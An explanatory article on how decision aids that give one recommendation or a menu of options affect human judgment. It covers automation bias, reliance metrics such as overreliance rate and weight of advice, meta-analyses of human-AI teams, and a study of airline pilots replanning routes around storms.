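# Single recommendations versus option menus in AI decision-support experiments

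## Decision aids and the forms their advice takes

A decision aid is a system that advises a person who makes the final decision. Examples include programs that propose a diagnosis to a physician after reading a patient's record, suggest an alternate airport to a pilot, or estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described a decision aid as a question-answerer and advice-giver that helps an operator decide what to do, and noted that a second human could also fill the role. Early computer versions handled tasks without much time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and prospecting for minerals, and many ran on handwritten if-then rules. Most newer aids learn from data instead, and some are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

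A decision aid can name one answer or action (a single recommendation) or name several candidates and leave the choice open (an option menu). It can also give a number without recommending an action, attach reasons to an answer, or withhold its answer until the person has thought. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis that draws on experiments with lay people and studies with pilots, describes the single recommendation as the usual form. It works well as long as the person can recognize a bad recommendation, but people often can't.

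### The basic experiment

In most experiments on decision aids, participants see a case, receive the aid's advice and make a decision, which the researchers compare with the correct answer. Other participants decide the same cases without the aid. The researchers need this second group to tell whether the aid helped, because people who get 80% of cases right with an aid might have got 85% right alone.

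The researchers know which cases come with wrong advice, often because they planted the errors, but the participants don't. This lets the researchers distinguish people who follow only good advice from people who follow any advice. They call following wrong advice overreliance. The design requires cases with settled answers, which are easier to find in some fields than in others. Zhang points out that in lending, two applicants with identical files can get the same recommendation, and then one defaults and the other doesn't.

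Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a fairly typical experiment. In it, 56 engineering students managed a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve, could occur. One group had to find and manage the faults without an aid. A second group had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, and a third had an aid that also listed the steps to take. For a fourth group, the aid also carried out those steps once the student confirmed them. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. Checking therefore took deliberate effort, but not much, because two to four readings were enough for most faults.

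The students with an aid performed better than those without one and found the work less demanding. This result is common when the advice is correct. Most disagreements in this field are about the effects of incorrect advice.

### One patient and six forms of advice

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain and shortness of breath. He has a tear in the wall of his aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart, but the physician does not know this yet. The decision aid rates a heart attack as more likely than a tear. This mistake is dangerous because drugs that thin the blood or dissolve clots help in many heart attacks but can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

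Suppose the aid assigns a probability of 45% to a heart attack, 25% to a blood clot in the lung, 15% to a torn aorta, 7% to inflammation of the sac around the heart, 4% to pneumonia, and the remaining 4% to everything else. A designer can produce very different screens from these numbers.

With a single recommendation the physician reads "heart attack" and nothing more.

With a ranked list of five conditions, she reads them all in order and finds the torn aorta in third place. Researchers call this a top-k list, where k is the fixed number of items. Physicians have long made such lists for themselves, and they call a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings a differential diagnosis.

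A prediction set is a menu whose length varies from case to case. The designer picks a rate, say 90%, and builds the sets so that they contain the right answer in that share of cases. In the crudest version, the program adds conditions, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes 90%. This man's set then holds four conditions, while a patient with an unmistakable case of shingles might get a set of one. The set's length shows the physician how unsure the system is about each patient, which a list that always has five conditions cannot do.

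A risk score gives her only a number or a category, such as "heart attack: 45%, high risk". She decides what to do about it, and in this case nothing on the screen suggests a problem with the aorta.

A decision aid with explanations might display "heart attack" along with the features that raised the probability, such as the patient's age, the type of pain and a change in the ECG. The diagnosis can still be wrong even if all of these features are recorded correctly.

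In the sixth form, the screen at first shows only a box where the physician types her own diagnosis. The aid's answer appears after she has entered it. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice.

Designers can combine these forms, and real products often do, for instance by showing a ranked list with a probability and a reason beside each item. Because one model can supply the advice for all six screens, an experimenter can hold the system's accuracy fixed, change only the display, and see whether people decide differently.

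### The scale of Sheridan and Verplank

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone, and its lower half covers forms of advice. The table applies levels 1 to 5 to the man with chest pain, using the condensed version that most later authors cite.

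| Level | What the computer does | What the physician gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Nothing; she works alone |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | Every condition that can cause chest pain |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The five likeliest conditions |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | "Heart attack" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | A treatment order that goes out when she clicks "approve" |

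At level 6 the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and above that the human has less and less say.

So the scale already separates a full set of alternatives, a narrowed few, a single suggestion, and a suggestion that the computer carries out on approval. However, the wording of the levels varies between sources. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table filled three pages and used arrows to show which party requests options, selects an action and approves it. The short list comes from an article that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, paraphrase the 1978 levels differently: at level 2 the computer supplies options, at level 3 it also suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may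 decline. A version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, has the computer rank the alternatives by priority at level 3. "Level 3" can therefore mean a shortlist, a ranking, or a menu with one item recommended. A physician might treat these differently, so it helps to check what participants saw before comparing two studies by their level numbers.

Researchers still use the scale despite considerable criticism. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used it to sort 36 systems that help people explore data through charts, and found that 20 of them offer the user a few options. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from human to computer implies that more automation must mean less human control, when a good design can have plenty of both. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the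 levels more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues add that the title of the 1978 table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit that later users forgot. Choosing one diagnosis for one patient fits that limit reasonably well, but approving a long plan with many dependent steps does not.

### Who selects the options

Reading the levels as a ladder has another problem. The scale places menus below single suggestions because supplying options seems like a smaller role than choosing among them. But Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when the party that gathers the options can also filter them, and the person who receives them has no other way of knowing what exists.

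If the list of five had left out the torn aorta, any condition the physician chose from it would have been wrong, even if she had compared all five carefully and ordered tests to tell them apart. The form of advice matters even when a human signs off on every decision, because whoever selects the options has already shaped the result. The physician could still think of a sixth condition, and an experiment can measure whether people still look beyond the options once they have advice in front of them.

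### Automation bias, anchoring and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search and checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996. It can lead to two kinds of error. A person commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, as when the physician reads "heart attack" and orders a clot-dissolving drug. An error of omission happens when a person misses something because the aid missed it, as when the aid displays no warning about the aorta and the physician never looks at it.

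Anchoring is a more general habit that also occurs without a machine. People who start from a given number or answer tend to adjust too little when other evidence points away from it. A physician who starts from "heart attack" may examine the patient thoroughly and still settle on a diagnosis too close to it. It can be hard to tell the two apart by the final decision alone, so it helps to record what people looked at.

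Manzey and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments with similar life-support simulations in which the aid displayed a false diagnosis. 21% of the participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. This suggests that a large part of the problem is that people don't look, which a designer can do something about. But in their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people look at the contradicting evidence and discount it, and that others look without taking it in.

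The older evidence is mixed on whether the form of advice changes how often this happens. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also told them how to respond. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. In a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira and colleagues on military command decisions, wrong advice also did the most harm when the aid named one best decision.

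In the 2012 life-support experiment, automation bias appeared with all three aids, regardless of how much of the work each aid took over. In a 2002 study with a similar simulation, participants whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking the diagnosis than participants who had to carry out the steps themselves. Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups in the 2002 study also differed in time pressure, so the cause of the extra checking is unclear.

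I would be cautious about using these results to choose between offering one answer and offering several. The icing aids and the life-support aids differed in how far they went from diagnosis to action, not in how many competing answers they offered. The list in the 2012 experiment gave steps to carry out rather than options to choose from.

### What a menu might do

There are two opposed expectations about option menus, and both are plausible.

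A menu of options prompts comparison. A physician who sees "torn aorta" listed below "heart attack" has a reason to ask how to distinguish the two, and may order the scan that does so. The menu also shows her that there are alternatives to the top answer. With a single recommendation, she would have to think of an alternative herself in order to reject it.

The other expectation is that a menu adds work and makes wrong options seem more credible. Five conditions take longer to rule out than one, and an emergency physician has little time. A condition she would never have considered may seem plausible because a computer listed it. She may also read only the first item, which would make the menu work like a single recommendation.

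An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose an aid's top answer is right for 70 of 100 patients, and its list of five answers includes the right one for 90, a figure researchers call the menu's coverage. If physicians who see only the top answer always accept it, which is a simplification, they make 70 correct diagnoses. Physicians who see the whole list have a chance to find the right answer for another 20 patients, but for the original 70 they also see four wrong alternatives. Finding the right answer for half of the 20 would add ten correct diagnoses, but abandoning a correct top answer for one in seven of the 70 would cancel that gain.

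For the last ten patients, the correct diagnosis isn't on the list. With either display, the physician gets those cases right only if she considers conditions the aid doesn't show, and a list of five plausible conditions could make her more or less likely to do so.

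## Measuring whether people rely on advice when they should

The acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice, is the easiest thing to measure in an experiment on decision aids. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers. But people should accept advice only when it is right, and the acceptance rate counts right and wrong advice the same way.

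### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose Ines and Tom work for an insurer and each judge the same 100 claims as genuine or fraudulent. Their aid is right about 80 of them, and both accept its advice 80 times.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

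Each claim has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one. Ines gets 92 claims right, 76 by accepting right advice and 16 by rejecting wrong advice. Tom gets 68, fewer than the 80 he would have got by accepting all the advice without reading the claims.

Two rates separate them:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given

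Ines has an overreliance rate of 20% (4 of 20) and an underreliance rate of 5% (4 of 80). Tom's rates are 80% (16 of 20) and 20% (16 of 80). It helps to check which denominator a study uses, because dividing Tom's 16 overreliance errors by all 100 claims would give a rate of 16% instead of 80%.

Tom's result is what one would expect from a person who can't tell good advice from bad. For such a person, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the expected accuracy as

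A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

where A is the acceptance rate and P is the aid's accuracy. With 80% for both, this comes to 68%. Their formulas also give the full range of scores that an acceptance rate allows. For this aid and an acceptance rate of 80%, it runs from 60% to 100%. And a reviewer who accepts 60 or fewer of the 100 pieces of advice cannot beat the aid, however well she chooses.

A designer who looks only at accuracy can also miss large differences in how people rely on advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to an aid that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they accept 90%, including all of the wrong advice.

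In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the first answer adds

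The overreliance rate still counts both people whom the aid misled and people who would have made the same mistake alone. To separate the two groups, many researchers have participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system.

Suppose a third reviewer, Ruth, judges the 100 claims alone before seeing the same aid's advice, and gets 60 right. She and the aid agree on 60 claims, and both are wrong on 10 of these. They disagree on the other 40, where the aid is right 30 times and Ruth 10 times. After seeing the advice, she switches to the aid's answer in 12 of the 30 cases where it is right and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. This raises her total from 60 correct decisions to 69.

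Ruth followed wrong advice 13 times out of 20, an overreliance rate of 65%. She switched from a right answer in only 3 of those cases. In the other 10, she had already chosen the same wrong answer before she saw any advice.

The switch fraction leaves out the cases where the two agreed from the start:

switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

Ruth's is 15 of 40, or 37.5%, while her acceptance rate is 75%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the disagreements further, by who was right:

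relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Ruth scores 40% (12 of 30) on relative AI reliance and 70% (7 of 10) on relative self-reliance. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the aid's advice, because repeating that answer doesn't show whether she relied on the aid or on herself.

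A much larger data set suggests that advice often has little effect in those cases. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI predicted that the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people who were already nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the AI's prediction matched their view, and changed them most when it contradicted their view. An acceptance rate would count the matching cases as following advice, even though the advice had almost no effect on the estimates.

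Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw highlighted words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without the highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

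They take the 71.9% as a sign that people without highlights could recognize wrong advice. This is doubtful, because these participants kept a right first answer 72% of the time but also kept a wrong one about 70% of the time. They seem to have stuck with their first answer regardless of who was right, and their accuracy after advice was 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% they managed alone. Anyone who ignores advice will score high on relative self-reliance, so that measure needs to be read alongside relative AI reliance.

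Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about whether reliance changed. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, their final answers matched the advice 80% of the time with one adviser and 85% with five. The switch fraction rose from 33% to 40%, relative AI reliance rose from 36% to 42%, and relative self-reliance stayed at 73%. Only the rise in matching answers was statistically significant, and they concluded that reliance had not increased. But with fewer than 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real change.

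Researchers use different names for the same reliance outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, compares the labels. When a person starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and takes it, the label is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third.

### Advice that is a number

When the answer is a number, such as a price, people can move part of the way toward the advice. The usual measure is

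weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who values a house at $200,000, sees an aid's figure of $240,000 and settles on $220,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because she moved half the distance to the aid's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she didn't move, and 1 would mean she adopted the aid's figure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 or above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the aid's figure had been $201,000 and she had moved to $205,000, her weight of advice would be 5. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) dropped cases where the advice and the first estimate nearly coincided.

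*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains the problem with measuring reliance by how close the final answer is to the advice. A final answer near the advice can come from a person who moved a long way toward it or from one who started there, and only the weight of advice distinguishes the two.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If people average their own estimate and the advice according to how precise they think each one is, a weight of 37% means they treat the advice as about 0.6 times as precise as their own estimate.

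The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the true price of the house. A high weight of advice is good if the aid is more accurate than the person and bad if it is less accurate, so researchers also need to report the error of the final estimates.

### Ability to tell, and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they answer "yes". It uses two rates. The hit rate H is how often they answer "yes" when they should, and the false alarm rate F is how often they answer "yes" when they shouldn't. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas:

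sensitivity d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. A higher d' means the person tells the cases apart better. A negative c means they answer "yes" on little evidence, and a positive c means they need a lot of evidence before answering "yes".

For Ines and Tom, let "yes" mean accepting the advice. Ines accepts 95% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives her a d' of about 2.5 and a c of −0.4. Tom accepts 80% of both, so his d' is 0 and his c is −0.84. He leans toward accepting advice but does not distinguish right advice from wrong.

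"Yes" can also refer to the case itself. Benk and Miller count a hit when a participant spots a theme that really is present in a word puzzle, so c measures whether an aid changes how much evidence people want before they report one. The two versions use the same formulas but measure different things. Both work poorly with few trials, because Z is infinite at 0% and 100%, and a participant who sees only three pieces of wrong advice may well reject all of them.

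### Accepting too little, or accepting the wrong things

Ruth scored 69 and the aid alone scores 80, so she would have done better by accepting all of its advice, even though her overreliance rate of 65% suggests that she should trust it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this kind of contradiction. It defines reliance as the chance that a person chooses the aid's answer when the two disagree, and compares it with the rate that an ideal decision-maker would choose given the same information.

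Suppose that 30 of Ruth's 40 disagreements with the aid concern typed claims and 10 concern handwritten ones. The aid is right about 27 of these typed claims but only 3 of the handwritten ones. An ideal reviewer who knows these odds follows the aid on typed claims and Ruth's initial judgment on handwritten ones. Including the 50 claims that Ruth and the aid both got right from the start, this reviewer scores 50 + 27 + 7 = 84.

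If the ideal reviewer were limited to Ruth's 15 switches, she would use them all on typed claims, where the aid is right 90% of the time, and would score 72 on average. Of Ruth's shortfall of 15 claims, 12 (from 84 to 72) therefore come from switching too rarely, and 3 (from 72 to 69) come from switching on the wrong claims.

Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. They divide each by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the aid, compared with whichever does better alone. Here that gain is 84 − 80 = 4. After this division, Ruth's reliance loss is 3 and her discrimination loss is 0.75. By their definition she underrelies, because she sided with the aid in 37.5% of disagreements and should have done so in 75%.

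Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations led people to accept the AI's answers too often. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. A general warning to be more skeptical would therefore not have helped them much, but information about where the AI tends to fail might have.

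The method is difficult to apply when every case is a different text, because nobody knows the real odds that the aid is right about each one. The ideal score can therefore only be estimated, and Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for it.

### What counts as following a menu

All the measures so far assume that the advice is one answer. With an option menu, researchers first have to decide whether following the advice means choosing the first item or choosing any item. A physician who reads a list headed by "heart attack" and chooses the third item, "torn aorta", has rejected the advice under the first definition and followed it under the second.

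Longer menus match more answers by chance. If a physician picked at random from 20 conditions, one recommended condition would match her pick 5% of the time, and a menu of five would match it 25% of the time. Physicians don't pick at random, so the overlap is usually larger. An experimenter has to measure how often unaided answers fall inside the menu and subtract that share from the agreement rate.

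In an invented example, physicians working alone name the aid's top condition in 50% of cases and one of its top five in 70%. When a second group sees only the top condition, 72% of their answers match it. When a third group sees all five, 85% of their answers are on the list. Subtracting the unaided share leaves 22 points for the single recommendation and 15 for the menu, so the single recommendation is more influential by this measure, even though raw agreement is higher with the menu.

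The menu had less room to change answers, because only 30% of unaided answers were outside it. It drew in half of those, while the single recommendation drew in 44% of the answers that had differed from it, so the ranking flips again. Both calculations are correct. The first counts how many decisions changed, and the second measures how strongly the advice influenced people who disagreed with it. Readers can work out both if a study reports the unaided share.

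Subtraction also misses movement within the menu. If a physician first thinks of the third item and then switches to the first, both answers are on the menu, although the menu may have changed her mind. To detect such switches, researchers need the menu positions of the initial and final answers.

Overreliance is also harder to define with a menu, because the right answer can be at the top, lower down or missing. If it is missing, choosing any item is overreliance in the ordinary sense. If it is lower down and the physician picks a wrong item, the classification depends on how the study scores the menu. Her error counts as a failure to use good advice if any menu containing the right answer is scored as correct, but it may count as following bad advice if only the top item is scored.

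Tsuchiya and Baba had a similar problem because the AI advisers on their panels often disagreed. They defined reliance as following the majority, so a participant persuaded by a lone dissenter counts as not relying on the panel.

### Design choices that change the result

Most of these measures require asking people to answer before they see the advice, which changes the task. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, and the extra step is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many real decisions don't include this step. The alternative is to use a separate unaided group, which shows how often people would have agreed with the aid on average but not which people changed their minds.

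Researchers also choose how often the aid is wrong. The model behind the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also made it sensible to distrust the AI, which it would not be in normal use. If an aid instead errs in only one of the 20 cases a participant sees, that participant's overreliance rate can only be 0% or 100%.

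The AI's accuracy can change which design looks best. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), people worked with an AI that recommended an answer, one that offered analysis, or one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance whether or not the AI was accurate. The AI that offered analysis reduced both overreliance and underreliance, but only when it performed poorly.

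Multiple-choice questions probably hide part of a menu's effect. One of the main benefits of a menu is that it brings up answers people hadn't thought of, but in a multiple-choice experiment everyone sees a list of possible answers, including people who receive no advice or only a single recommendation. Free-text answers avoid this problem, but then someone has to decide whether "aortic dissection" and "torn aorta" are the same answer.

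Many experiments also put participants through long runs of similar cases, often 20 to 50. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether this alone makes people careless. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five choices, with an AI's answer shown above the text. The researchers put exactly one wrong AI answer in each block of five biographies so they could track overreliance over time.

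It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions. Agreement with the AI also rose, and people worked faster. In the group that did everything in one sitting, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

Fatigue would explain this, but so would growing trust in an AI that was right 80% of the time. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If fatigue were the cause, this group should have been more careful. The two groups did not differ clearly overall, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have been restful and the cause remains unclear. Either way, an overreliance rate from a 50-case experiment may be higher than the rate for someone who consults an aid twice a day.

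A comparison of formats also needs advice of equal quality. Tsuchiya and Baba made each of their AI advisers right on exactly 70% of the cases, but a majority of three can be right more often than any one of its members. Their participants did better with three advisers than with one in two of three tasks, and part of that gain may have come from better advice rather than from seeing several opinions. A menu raises the same question, because it contains the right answer more often than its top item is right. That extra coverage is an advantage of the format itself. But if a researcher produces the menu and the single recommendation with two different models, or with separate prompts to one model, their top answers may also differ in accuracy, which would make it hard to attribute the result to format.

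### People with AI, compared with either alone

Ruth scored 60 alone and 69 with advice, while the aid alone scored 80. The advice helped her, but the insurer would have got better decisions by using the aid alone. This pattern is common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine experiments that used different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

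The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than using the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by saying that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing wrong advice about it. That fits the results, though they didn't test it directly.

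Combinations also had a negative average effect in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), which made up about 85% of the results. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference. The experiments varied greatly, so these averages don't reliably predict how any particular aid will perform.

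Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They recoded all 74 papers in the analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its uncertainty range included zero.

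The argument is plausible, since it's hard to learn where an aid fails without finding out that it did. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result, and Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Feedback is also slow or absent in much real work. For example, an insurer may never learn that a claim it paid was fraudulent.

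The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI with a meta-analysis that AI agents run and update as new studies appear. In October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

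This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Crowdworkers, who do online tasks for small fees and are the participants in many decision-aid experiments, improved less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies that differ in their participants or explanations tend to differ in other ways too.

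## What a single recommendation does to the search for alternatives

A person who receives a single recommendation can still look for alternatives. Most experiments record only the final decision, which doesn't show whether the person looked or why they stopped. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recorded much more by having airline pilots think aloud while rerouting flights around storms.

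### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

The 30 volunteers were pilots at eight major airlines and averaged about 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. All three versions showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the fuel use and arrival time of any route.

With the first version, pilots sketched their own routes by clicking on navigation points. With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The third version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. The researchers told the pilots they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

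Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route, or one on the same side of the storm, and how many worked out routes on more than one side.

| Case | The computer's route | Chose it: sketching / on request / automatic | Explored more than one side: sketching / on request / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
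| 1 | Reasonable | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | Better than the alternative | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4 | Slightly faster, somewhat riskier | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland toward Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took that route, which turned back toward the destination soon after passing the storm. Six of the other ten, who sketched their routes, stayed farther north and left themselves more room.

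Layton and colleagues trace this difference to the work of drawing a route. Pilots who sketched their own route had to choose each leg separately. To decide whether to turn south yet, they zoomed in on a part of the map where the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted. Pilots with a ready-made route mostly looked at it on the map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

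The researchers had made a similar mistake. They expected pilots with automatic suggestions to think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this applied to Case 1.

### The poor route in Case 3

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with storms scattered over a wide area. Because the program treated the forecast as certain, it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. Layton and colleagues chose the case to see whether pilots would use their own knowledge of Texas storms to reject the suggestion.

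One pilot who sketched routes, three who could request them, and four who received the suggestion automatically took the eastern route. But nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had explored routes on more than one side of the storms, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor suggestion must have looked at an alternative first.

The count of nine may overstate how widely this group searched. These pilots already had one detour on the screen, so one more route was probably enough to count as exploring both sides, while pilots who sketched routes had to draw two. Still, they clearly did more than accept the recommended detour.

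### How a suggestion wins by default

The record of one pilot in the automatic group shows how this happened. He compared the suggested route with the original one before looking at any weather. The suggested route could easily look better, because the original ran straight into a thunderstorm.

He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route. He rejected it because the program predicted moderate turbulence at altitudes up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the route. He had no third route in mind, so he took the eastern one. In the interview afterward, he said he would prefer the western route.

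Several pilots in the automatic group ruled out the western route on a single criterion, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects. This saves effort, but it kept these pilots from weighing a bumpy last third of the flight against the danger of flying between two growing storms. They held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion, which they kept because they had found no replacement.

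Pilots could also avoid the turbulence by flying higher. One pilot who could request routes found moderate turbulence on his own western route, raised the planned altitude for that stretch, and eventually chose to fly west.

The computer had built the suggested route to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain, so checking it against the same forecast would tend to confirm it. This made the check less informative than it probably seemed. The route left little room for error in the forecast, and pilots had to think of that weakness themselves.

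This is early closure of the search, in which a person stops looking before properly comparing the alternatives. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for it. I think they are right, at least for design purposes. An overreliance rate doesn't distinguish a pilot who accepts a bad route at once from one who accepts it after rejecting one alternative. Advice to consider an alternative might help the first pilot, but the second has already done so.

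People can also stop looking for alternatives early without a computer's suggestion. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose it one leg at a time. From Pueblo he headed for Amarillo because it was farther from a storm than the other option, and his next choice from there led him east. He never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one, and he too said afterward that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

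### When the suggestion helped

Case 2 shows how pilots can choose a less efficient route without a suggestion. A line of storms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The winds favored going north, but the southern part of the line looked smaller on the map. The southern routes that pilots chose used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

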